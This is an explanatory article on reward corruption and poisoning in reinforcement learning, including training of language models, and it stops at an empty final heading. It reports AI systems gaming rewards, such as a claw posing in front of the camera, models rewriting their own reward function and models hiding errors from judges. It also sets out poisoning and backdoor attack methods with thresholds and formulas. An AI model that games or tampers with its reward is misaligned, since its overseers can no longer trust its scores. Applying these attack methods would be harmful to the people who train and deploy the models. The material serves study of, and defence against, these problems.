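# Corrupted and poisoned rewards in reinforcement learning

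## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Engineers have long used this method for control problems and video games. AI companies now also use it to turn raw language models, which only continue a piece of text, into assistants that answer questions and solve problems.

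The reward is the agent's only evidence of what the designer wants. The true reward is the one the designer meant the agent to receive. A reward is corrupted when it differs from the true reward for any reason, such as a faulty sensor, a mistake in a formula or an intruder, and the agent then learns from the corrupted reward instead. In reward poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts rewards during learning so that the agent learns what the attacker wants.

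*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of a learning system that attackers target: the environment and the agent's observations, rewards, actions and policy. Tampering with rewards is unusual among these attacks because the agent can observe its surroundings perfectly and run a flawless learning algorithm, yet still learn the wrong behaviour, since the algorithm fits false rewards as readily as true ones.

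### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic parts with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, such as "switch on below 70, otherwise off". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many episodes (complete runs of the task), the agent has learned that heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one.

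The mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real agents often see only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees just the wall in front of it. A more general version of the model covers these cases, but the simpler one is enough to follow most arguments about rewards.

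An agent that maximised only its next reward would never accept a cost now for a gain later. What it maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

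Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy as well, so the useful quantity is the expected return, an average over what might happen. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on. It obeys a simple recursion:

Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected Q-value at the next step

Because of the recursion, if someone changes the reward in one state, the Q-values also shift in every earlier state from which the agent might reach it. The shift shrinks with each step of distance.

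### Why only differences in return matter

In a made-up example, a delivery robot reaches a fork where going left has a Q-value of 10.0 and going right has a Q-value of 9.8. If the robot picks the action with the higher Q-value, it goes left. Adding 0.3 to the reward for turning right raises that action's Q-value to 10.1, and once the robot has tried that route often enough to find the bonus, it goes right every time.

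At another fork, left is worth 10 and right is worth 2. Adding 7 to the reward for turning right is more than twenty times the earlier change, but the robot still goes left because 9 is less than 10. Adding 50 to the rewards for both turns doesn't change the robot's choice at either fork. The attack cost of poisoning is the size of the attacker's changes to the rewards, summed over all steps. These two forks show why attack cost alone is a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best.

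The attacker has to shift the return, which is not the same as any single reward. At the close fork with γ = 0.9, if the extra 0.3 comes ten steps down the right-hand route instead of at the turn, discounting reduces it to about 0.1, too little to close a gap of 0.2. But if that route goes on indefinitely, a bonus of only 0.03 at every step adds up to a discounted 0.3 and changes the robot's choice. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the alternatives last equally long. If one route takes more steps, the robot collects the constant more often there, so a positive constant can make dawdling the better policy.

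Many learning algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions gradually rather than jumping straight to the best one. When two actions earn nearly the same reward, a small change in reward shifts these probabilities first and the settled behaviour later. The direction of the shift still depends on which action earns more after the change.

### Where the reward comes from

In the textbook setting, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, but in practice someone has to build it. There are four common ways to do this, and errors or attackers can enter each one at different points.

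The reward can come from **a programmed formula**, as it does for the thermostat and in CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. In the version that Lambert describes, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track. A person can edit the formula or its constants, and the measurements it uses can be wrong. For example, if the thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees high, the unchanged formula rewards the agent for keeping the room between 65 and 69 degrees.

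**A reward model trained on preference labels.** Nobody can write a formula for a good letter of condolence, but most people can look at two letters and pick the better one. A preference label records such a choice. The designer collects many labels and trains a reward model, usually itself an adapted language model, to predict them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established the recipe, used 33,000 prompts for this stage, according to Lambert. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard method turns two scores into a predicted preference:

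P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training widens the gap in favour of whichever answer the label marks as better. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, because here too only the gap matters.

Someone who wants to alter this kind of reward can choose which prompts and answers the labellers see, change the labels, or tamper with the finished model. Reversing one label makes training push the gap between that pair's scores in the wrong direction. It can also affect the scores of other answers, because the reward model generalises to answers that nobody labelled. The labeller may also be a language model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one machine preference costs under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are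 noisy but show little bias, while machine labels are consistent but biased. Random noise tends to average out over a large set of labels, but a consistent bias reaches the reward model largely intact.

For some tasks, a program can check whether the model's answer is right. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its response, compare it with the correct answer, 77, and return a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small trials with known results. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this method requires tasks to have a verifiable right answer.

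Here the answer key, the tests and the code that extracts the answer can all be altered. If an entry in the key is wrong, the agent is rewarded for the matching wrong answer and not for the correct one. Tests that check too few cases are a less obvious problem. One of Lambert's examples checks a program for Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it) at three inputs, so a program that only stored those three results would pass. An agent that exploits a flaw like this, with no outside attacker, is reward hacking.

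**A language-model judge applying a rubric.** A rubric is a set of written criteria, and the judge is a language model that reads an answer and scores it against them. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Of its ten criteria, five are hard rules, such as that there are exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period, and five are softer principles about clarity and interest. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

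reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s is the judge's score on each criterion and w its weight. They separate three components: a generator that produces the rubric, often a fresh one for each prompt; the judge; and an aggregation step that combines the scores.

The reward can be changed through the generator's criteria, the judge's model or instructions, or the weights in the aggregation step. For example, a rubric for medical questions might give 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for a warning about dosage and 2 for brevity. A long, correct answer with the warning earns 8, and a short, correct answer without it earns 7. If the warning's weight is cut from 3 to 1, the long answer earns only 6 and the short one scores higher, although the rubric still asks for the warning and the task is still to answer correctly.

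A judge can also score answers wrongly even when nobody has tampered with the rubric. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, formatting and required output format can affect the scores, and Lambert cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently and favoured their own answers over other models' answers. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reward to open-ended tasks, but the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

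A single training run may mix these sources. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a model built to reason through problems at length, combined automatic checks with reward models. A language-model judge can also supply the preference labels used to train a reward model. The score must then reach the learning algorithm, and anyone who can alter it on the way can corrupt the reward without tampering with its source. This affects only the episodes whose scores the intruder rewrites, while changing the judge, or a rubric used for a whole subject area, affects every answer scored with it.

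### How reward trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in the terms above: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. In most training of this kind, though, the model gets a score only when the answer is complete. Lambert explains that developers usually treat the whole answer as one action and leave out discounting, so the return is the answer's score.

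Training then repeats a short loop. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, one of the four sources scores them, and the learning algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely.

The algorithm determines how strongly each answer counts. DeepSeek introduced a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Developers therefore often select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

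The same arithmetic gives an isolated scoring error a surprisingly strong effect. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem and the check mistakenly passes one of them. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passed answer gets a weight of about +2.6. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, each right answer gets only +1. A variant of GRPO that Lambert describes doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The weights are then 0.875 for the false pass and 0.5 for each right answer in the evenly split group, which is a smaller imbalance.

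Repetition adds to this. Lambert reports that training with automatic checks can pass over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and a wrong entry in an answer key can reward a wrong answer on each pass. However, many training runs subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from the starting model's. The penalty limits how far any reward, corrupted or not, can move the model. Several teams training reasoning models have removed it to let the model explore further.

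## How corrupted rewards are classified

An answer key can contain a wrong entry because someone mistyped it or because an intruder changed it. The agent learns the same wrong answer either way, but the people running the training need to know which happened. Proofreading would catch a typing error but would not stop an intruder from changing the key again.

Most published schemes for sorting corrupted rewards use a single feature, such as the part of the system that an attacker touches, which leaves too much out. A fuller description covers what caused the corruption, what the attacker wants (if there is an attacker), how much the attacker knows, when the change happens, whether it responds to the agent's progress, and where it enters the system. These six features vary more or less independently. For example, researchers have studied attackers who have a particular behaviour in mind and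 know everything about the agent, as well as attackers with the same kind of goal who know nothing about it.

### What caused the corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a formal model. They take an ordinary Markov decision process and add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

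observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

When nothing is wrong, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In the paper's example of a **sensor fault**, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Rewards in the model range from 0 to 1, and in the shower C returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

Their example of a **misspecified formula** is a real case from 2016, in which Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The reward was the game's own score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and never finished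 the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game computed the score correctly, but the reward still counts as corrupted because the designers meant to reward winning races.

**Exploitation by the agent** overlaps with misspecification. In a set of combat tasks built on the video game StarCraft II, a team of agents received reward for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemy units regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again instead of destroying them. This reward was both misspecified and exploited, because the formula was flawed and the agents learned to take advantage of the flaw. A fault can also do harm without being exploited, as the thermostat's faulty thermometer did.

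**Tampering by the agent** occurs when the agent changes the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and say an intelligent agent might do it. In 2024, Denison and colleagues produced a small-scale version by training language models on a sequence of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which no task had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the rate was below one percent in tasks kept out of training. Neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The same review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may never arise outside a laboratory, so the result is evidence that models can tamper with their reward, but not a good measure of how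 often they would.

The remaining cause is **an outside attacker**. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, give the example of a rival who changes a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1. None of the four numbered examples from Everitt and colleagues includes an attacker. They mention program bugs, deceived supervisors and hijacked channels, but don't say who might do the hijacking. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), lists the model's uses as wireheading, side effects, avoiding supervision and sensory malfunction. That list doesn't include an attacker either.

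The corruption function C can describe an attacker's deliberate change to the reward as easily as a short circuit. Everitt and colleagues remark that the source of the corruption "is unimportant" in their basic model. That is true for the learner, but the source matters to whoever has to repair the system.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Some attackers only want to lower the agent's true return. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that delays rewards at random or withholds some of them. It reduced agents playing Atari games to nearly random play.

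An attacker with a target policy wants the agent to learn particular behavior. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) use the example of a corridor of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Without an attack, the agent learns to walk right. The attacker wants it to walk left whenever it is at the left-hand end, so that it keeps bumping into the wall. Their definition of a target policy lets the attacker accept several actions in a given state or have no preference there, and they note that many attackers would care about only a few states. If the agent seldom visits those states, the attacker can fully achieve its goal while barely changing the agent's overall return.

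A backdoor is even harder to detect from the return. MARNet, an attack on teams of cooperating agents that Wu and colleagues also describe, alters the agents' rewards and actions and places a trigger in their surroundings. The team plays normally until the trigger appears and then plays far worse, so its average performance over episodes without the trigger would not reveal the attack.

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge with terms borrowed from computer security. A white-box attacker can see inside the system. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and reads the agent's current Q-values at every step, so only future random events are hidden. A black-box attacker lacks this access. The one in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with no information about the environment or the agents' algorithm. It steers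 the agents into collecting data for it, then uses the data to attack. With well-chosen settings, this attack was not much less efficient than the best possible white-box attack. Keeping the details of a training system secret may therefore give less protection than one would hope, at least against an attacker who has time to explore.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a black-box attacker that tries to make a learner built on neural networks adopt a target policy. No earlier method handled this combination, so the researchers compared their attack with weaker ones they had designed themselves. This comparison is less informative than one with an established method would have been.

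Papers define "grey-box" differently. Lei and colleagues use it to mean partial access to the agent's parameters, structure or training method. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a grey-box attacker knows nothing about the environment but starts with a target policy, while a black-box attacker has only a reward function expressing its goal and must work out the policy.

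### When the change happens and whether it adapts

If an agent learns from a stored dataset, the rewards can be corrupted before learning begins. The Policy Contrast Attack, also covered in Wu and colleagues' survey, changes the rewards in the dataset so that good policies look poor and poor ones look good. Attacking during learning is harder. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker with a stored dataset has all the data at once, whereas an attacker on a live run must decide on each change as the reward arrives.

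*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates reward hacking during training from reward hacking during inference, when people are using the model. Once learning has stopped, corrupting the reward has an effect only if the system still uses it. For example, a language model can write several answers and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. A flaw in the reward model then changes what the user reads without changing the language model.

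A system that keeps learning from its users has no clear division between learning and use. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that treats the mood of each reply as its reward. If it compliments a hostile user and gets an angry reply, it learns that compliments are bad. The user has only given feedback through the normal route, without breaking into anything. As a real example, they cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. Tay only loosely fits the definition of reward poisoning, because the account describes people feeding it things to say rather than falsifying a score.

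A change made to rewards during learning can be fixed or adaptive. In a fixed attack, the amount added depends only on the state, the action and the next state. This in effect replaces the reward function, and the agent learns the new one in the usual way. In an adaptive attack, the amount also depends on how far the agent's learning has progressed. In the corridor, a fixed attack would keep adding the same amounts on every visit. An adaptive attacker could watch the agent's Q-values, stop once they favoured the wall, and change rewards elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues show that adaptive attacks can be much faster than fixed ones.

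The corruption function C depends only on the state and the true reward, so it can describe shower sensors, flawed scores and fixed attacks. It can't describe an adaptive attack unless "state" is redefined to include everything the agent has learned so far.

### Where the corruption enters

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker intercepts each reward between the environment and the agent and adds a number to it. The Policy Contrast Attack also changes numbers directly, but in stored data.

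Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study attacks on language models that learn from a fixed collection of human preferences. They distinguish an attacker who flips labels already in the collection from one who adds new comparisons to it. Flipping is more restricted because the attacker can only use the existing pairs of answers. Their attacker tries to bring the trained model close to a target policy with as few flips as possible, so it is natural to measure the attack by the number of labels flipped rather than by the total change in rewards. They also observe that the effect of one false label is harder to predict than that of one false reward, because a label has only two possible values and affects the policy indirectly.

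The judge is a further place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking by the thing a model exploits, and they distinguish four levels:

- surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or flattery
- shortcuts that reach an acceptable result without the intended work, such as a guessed answer with invented reasoning attached
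- the evaluator itself, whether it is a reward model, a judge or a checking program
- the environment, including the tests, tools and logs through which people supervise the model

They place models that conceal errors in a judge's blind spots at the evaluator level. They also place grading by rubric there, but the rubric should be classified separately. In the medical rubric imagined earlier, the judge scored every criterion correctly, but the lower weight for the dosage warning changed which answer won. Testing only the judge would not reveal this problem.

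### The 2025 survey's scheme

Wu and colleagues divide attacks on reinforcement learning into four classes according to what the attacker perturbs: the state, the action, the reward function or the model. A summary table adds whether each attack works at training time or at test time and whether it is white-box or black-box. For someone responsible for guarding one component, this is a sensible arrangement. It is much less helpful for understanding rewards. The section on reward attacks is a plain list of five works, and the table marks all five as black-box methods that act on the reward at training time. The other questions separate them:

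| Work in the reward class | Aim | Timing | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on offline teams of agents | Target policy for the whole team | Before learning | Stored rewards |
| RankPoison | A chosen trait, such as longer text | Before learning | Preference labels |
| Delayed rewards | Lower return, or chosen actions in chosen states | During learning | Reward stream |
| ReLara | Faster learning | During learning | Reward stream |
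| Policy Contrast Attack | Lower return | Before learning | Stored rewards |

The attack on offline teams changes the stored rewards so that each agent does best by following the target policy, whatever its teammates do. The targeted form of the delayed-reward attack got agents to take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the targeted states.

ReLara is a training method, not an attack. A helper agent generates extra rewards for a second agent because the environment's own rewards come too rarely to learn from. It is probably in the list by mistake, but it shows how closely poisoning resembles reward shaping, an old technique of teaching an agent by deliberately adding to its reward. Zhang and colleagues say their framework would serve a teacher as well as an attacker. The arithmetic is the same for both, so a deliberate change is poisoning only when the person making it wants the agent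 to learn something the designer doesn't want it to learn.

Sorting by component also separates related attacks. MARNet manipulates rewards but is listed under attacks on the state, as is a group of "environment" attacks whose methods include altering the reward function. The older survey by Lei and colleagues similarly has classes for state and action, environment, and reward. It says attacks in every class might affect the same things (the state, action, reward, environment and policy), so a defender who knows the component learns where the attacker got in but very little about what the attack will affect.

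### Random perturbation, poisoning and reward hacking

A random perturbation is an error that nobody chose, and learning algorithms can tolerate a good deal of it. If every reward at the delivery robot's close fork were wrong by up to 5 points, as often too high as too low, the robot would need more attempts to settle on a route but would still end up going left. The small, steady bonus for turning right, by contrast, changed its choice. Everitt and colleagues argue that corruption is harder to handle than noise because the observed reward may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

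In poisoning, an attacker chooses the errors, whereas in reward hacking the agent seeks out errors that are already there. This is why a few corrupt states can ruin a policy. In all of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if errors fell at random. The errors are also large, with a high observed reward where the true reward is close to zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one.

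The terminology is not settled. Wang and colleagues treat reward tampering and specification gaming as synonymous with reward hacking or close to it, and in some older work "reward hacking" meant only wireheading. When hacking and tampering are distinguished, hacking means exploiting an existing flaw in the reward, while tampering means introducing one.

Some cases are hard to classify even with fixed definitions. The random delays that ruined the Atari agents are poisoning because someone intended them, but they look like noise, and a log of the rewards might not show that they were deliberate. They also do more harm than ordinary noise, because a late reward gives credit to whichever action the agent has just taken.

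Another border case comes from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues retell. The researchers wanted an agent to grasp an object with a robotic claw. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to success, and the agent learned from their choices. Because the clips showed the scene from a single angle, the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grip the object without touching it. The people's labels were therefore wrong even though they truthfully reported what they saw.

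Dharna and colleagues classify this case as exploitation of reward and score functions. Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, next to reward tampering and rewritten tests. Both placements are defensible, since the single camera was a weakness from the start but the agent exploited it by changing what its judges could see. The fix slightly favours the environment level, because the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge and did not change how labels were turned into reward.

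### Loosened constraints

Designers often build constraints into a reward along with a goal. A constraint may be a penalty for an action, a separate cost that must stay under a threshold, or a criterion in words, such as the dosage warning. Constraint loosening is a change that weakens or removes a constraint but leaves the goal the same.

None of the classifications described above has a class for loosening. The closest match is in *AI Finds A Way*, where Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment is "insufficiently constrained", so that the agent exploits a glitch or an omission. Correcting the reward fixes the first kind, and enforcing a limit that had been left implicit fixes the second. They call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environmental limits specify a task together.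 But their second category is for limits that nobody had spelled out, whereas loosening starts from a limit that the designer did put into the reward.

Corruption that weakens a safeguard can fall into nearly every existing class. An engineer who sets a penalty too low has misspecified a formula. An agent that deletes an inconvenient check has tampered with its reward, and an intruder who lowers the same penalty has poisoned it. The change can be in a constant in the reward stream, in preference labels that favour answers without the warning, in a judge's instructions or in a rubric's weights. Wu and colleagues' scheme would put most of these under the reward function, but a limit enforced by the simulator under the environment.

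The attacker's aim is the hardest part of an attack to classify. Someone who removes a delivery robot's penalty for driving across gardens may want a policy that differs from the designer's only in letting the robot cross them. The robot could deliver as many parcels as before, so a search for lost deliveries would not reveal the attack.

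## When false rewards can force a chosen behaviour

Some changes to the reward leave the agent's best policy the same, however large they are, while others replace it even when they are small. Researchers have worked out when an attacker can make several simplified kinds of agent learn a chosen policy. The answers depend on whether the attacker is limited by a cap on each change, a fixed range for every reward, or a cap on the total change.

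### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Adding 50 to both turns at the delivery robot's fork made no difference to its choice, because only differences in return matter. Potential-based shaping extends this idea to whole journeys. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds this amount to the reward for every move:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

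Over an episode, almost all of these additions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every path from the starting state. By the same reasoning, the Q-value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same.

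If γ = 0.9 and two neighbouring rooms have potentials of 1 and 2, walking from the first to the second adds 0.8 to the reward, and walking back adds −1.1. After discounting, the round trip adds −0.19, the same as staying in the first room for two steps, each of which adds −0.1 before discounting. The agent therefore gains nothing by walking back and forth. It could gain if the designer instead added 0.8 for entering the second room and subtracted nothing for leaving it.

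Zhang and colleagues credit a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell with showing that this kind of shaping can speed up learning while preserving the best policy. They add that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Shaping of this kind is useless to an attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy. Multiplying every potential by 1,000 makes the changes to the rewards a thousand times larger, but an agent with enough time to learn still settles on the policy it would have learned anyway.

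### A cap on each change

Zhang and colleagues study an agent that uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts one entry after each step. The attacker may add any amount between −Δ and +Δ to each reward. Adding the full Δ at every step would raise the return by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, no attack within this cap can keep a Q-value further than Δ/(1 − γ) from its correct value.

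To reverse a choice, the attacker can push the best action's Q-value down by that amount and push another action's up by the same amount. The largest gap that it can close is therefore 2Δ/(1 − γ). Turning this around gives a threshold for the cap:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state

If the cap is below Δ₁, the agent eventually learns the best policy despite the attack. A related threshold, Δ₂, uses the largest gap that the target policy would have to overturn instead of the smallest gap. If the cap is below Δ₂, the attacker may be able to disrupt the agent but can't make it keep to the target policy everywhere.

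Zhang and colleagues also give a threshold above which an attack always works:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap that the target policy has to overturn

They prove this by constructing the attack. They raise the Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lower those of the competing actions by the same amount, and calculate the rewards that would produce the new values. Each reward changes by at most the change in its own Q-value plus γ times the change at the next step. This total is at most Δ, so the attack stays within the cap.

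In their corridor of five positions, each move costs 0.1, reaching the goal pays 1, and γ is 0.9. At the left-hand end, walking right is worth about 0.385, while bumping into the wall once and then walking right is worth about 0.247. This gap of about 0.14 gives Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the theorems do not settle what happens between them. Attacks with a cap of 0.1 succeeded in simulations, so an attack can succeed below Δ₃.

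Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders design rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide margin. The margin has to be wider when the agent looks further ahead, because small distortions add up over more steps. With γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same margin gives a lower threshold only a tenth as high. The guarantee applies to what the agent eventually learns, and it assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its learning rate shrinks over time. The simulations kept the learning rate constant, so they illustrate the theorems but don't match their conditions exactly.

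### Why fixed attacks can be slow

An attack that is certain to work eventually may still take too long to be useful. Zhang and colleagues measure how long an attack takes by counting the steps on which the agent's Q-values don't yet produce the target policy. They call this count "attack cost", but it measures time, not the total size of the changes to the rewards.

The corridor shows why a fixed attack can be slow. The target policy has the agent walk right everywhere except at the left-hand end, so the attacker's rewards lead the agent away from the one place where it has something new to learn. The agent gets there only by exploring, which in this algorithm means acting at random 10% of the time. Half of those actions go left, so once the agent has learned to walk right, it steps left only 5% of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, each extra position in the corridor multiplies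 the expected wait by about 19. The wait grows exponentially because this way of exploring is crude. An agent that deliberately sought out unfamiliar states would reach the left-hand end much sooner.

An adaptive attacker instead makes walking left attractive until the agent reaches the wall and learns to bump into it, and then teaches the agent to walk right from the other positions. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an attack can succeed in polynomially many steps, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states.

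The proof requires a high enough cap and an attacker who targets only a few states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by 20.

In runs of 100,000 steps on the five-position corridor, a fixed attack with a cap of 0.2 left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 steps, while an adaptive attack with a cap of 1 left it off target for about 30. These attacks had different caps, but another experiment gave every attack a cap of 2 and varied the corridor from 3 to 12 states. The time off target grew roughly exponentially with the corridor's length for the best fixed attack found, and only linearly for the adaptive ones. With a cap of 0.1 on the original corridor, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. An attacker therefore needs to make large changes to the rewards to benefit from adapting, and large changes are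 presumably easier to notice.

### Making the alternatives worse

An attacker whose individual changes are capped can still alter every reward throughout training. Other researchers limit the total size of the changes, called the attack cost, and study how it grows with T, the number of episodes. They count an attack as efficient if this total grows more slowly than T, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

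At the delivery robot's close fork, adding 0.3 to the reward for turning right was enough to change the robot's choice. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for turning left would work just as well. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries while it is learning and turns left on only 100 of them. The attacker would change the rewards by a total of 2,970 if it added 0.3 on each of the 9,900 right turns, but by only 30 if it subtracted 0.3 on each of the 100 left turns.

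Attacks that keep the total change to rewards small use the same method. The attacker leaves the reward for the target action unchanged and lowers the rewards for the alternatives, so it alters a reward only when the agent takes another action. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the smallest reduction that works. For each alternative, the attacker subtracts the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the target action's, plus a safety margin that is larger in states the agent would visit less often. If an alternative is already worse by at least that margin, the attacker leaves its reward unchanged.

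How often the agent departs from the attacker's target policy depends on how well it learns. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, and for many standard algorithms it grows roughly as √T. Leaving out constants, that is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. Under the false rewards, the best policy is the attacker's target, so the better the agent learns, the less the attacker has to alter the rewards. Once the agent has settled, almost all the rewards it receives are true, and someone who inspected them only then would find little wrong.

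### When rewards cannot go low enough

To make the alternatives worse than the chosen behaviour, an attacker must be able to lower their rewards far enough. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this may be impossible when every reward must lie between 0 and 1.

One example has two states, pictured here as rooms, and each episode lasts two steps. In the first room, staying gives a reward of 0.25 and moving to the second room gives 1. In the second room, staying gives 0.6 and moving back gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever room it is in.

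An agent that starts in the first room and stays there earns 0.25 on each of two steps, for a total of 0.5. It could instead move to the second room on the first step and stay there on the second. The attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but no lower. Staying in the second room is a target action, so its reward remains 0.6. The agent therefore earns at least 0.6 by moving, so no reduction the attacker is allowed to make will keep it in the first room.

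If rewards could be negative, a reward of −0.2 for moving would bring that route down to 0.4 and the attack would succeed. Rangi and colleagues show that with unbounded rewards an attacker can force any target policy on any learner whose regret grows roughly as √T. The total corruption this takes also grows roughly as √T, and the attacker needs no detailed prior knowledge of the environment. They argue that an attacker can't rely on succeeding with much less. A learning algorithm called BARBAR-RL, published in 2021, still learns well if the total corruption grows more slowly than √T.

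The impossibility result applies only to attackers who never change the target action's reward. In the first room, an attacker could raise the reward for staying from 0.25 to 0.35, so that staying twice would earn 0.7. But the agent would then stay almost every time, so the attacker would have to add 0.2 in reward in nearly every episode that started there, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T. The result also depends on the attacker caring what the agent does in the second room. If every episode started in the first room and the attacker had no interest in the second, it could also reduce the 0.6. This would add little to the total change, since the agent would seldom go there.

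Rangi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can replace the agent's actions. Whenever the agent chooses something other than the target action, the attacker carries out the target action and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then has no effect on which state it reaches, and choosing the target action always earns a higher reward. This combined attack works even with bounded rewards and again requires total tampering of around √T, although replacing actions without altering rewards can fail. Limits on rewards also constrain attackers who try to plant backdoors.

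### An exact test for linear decision processes

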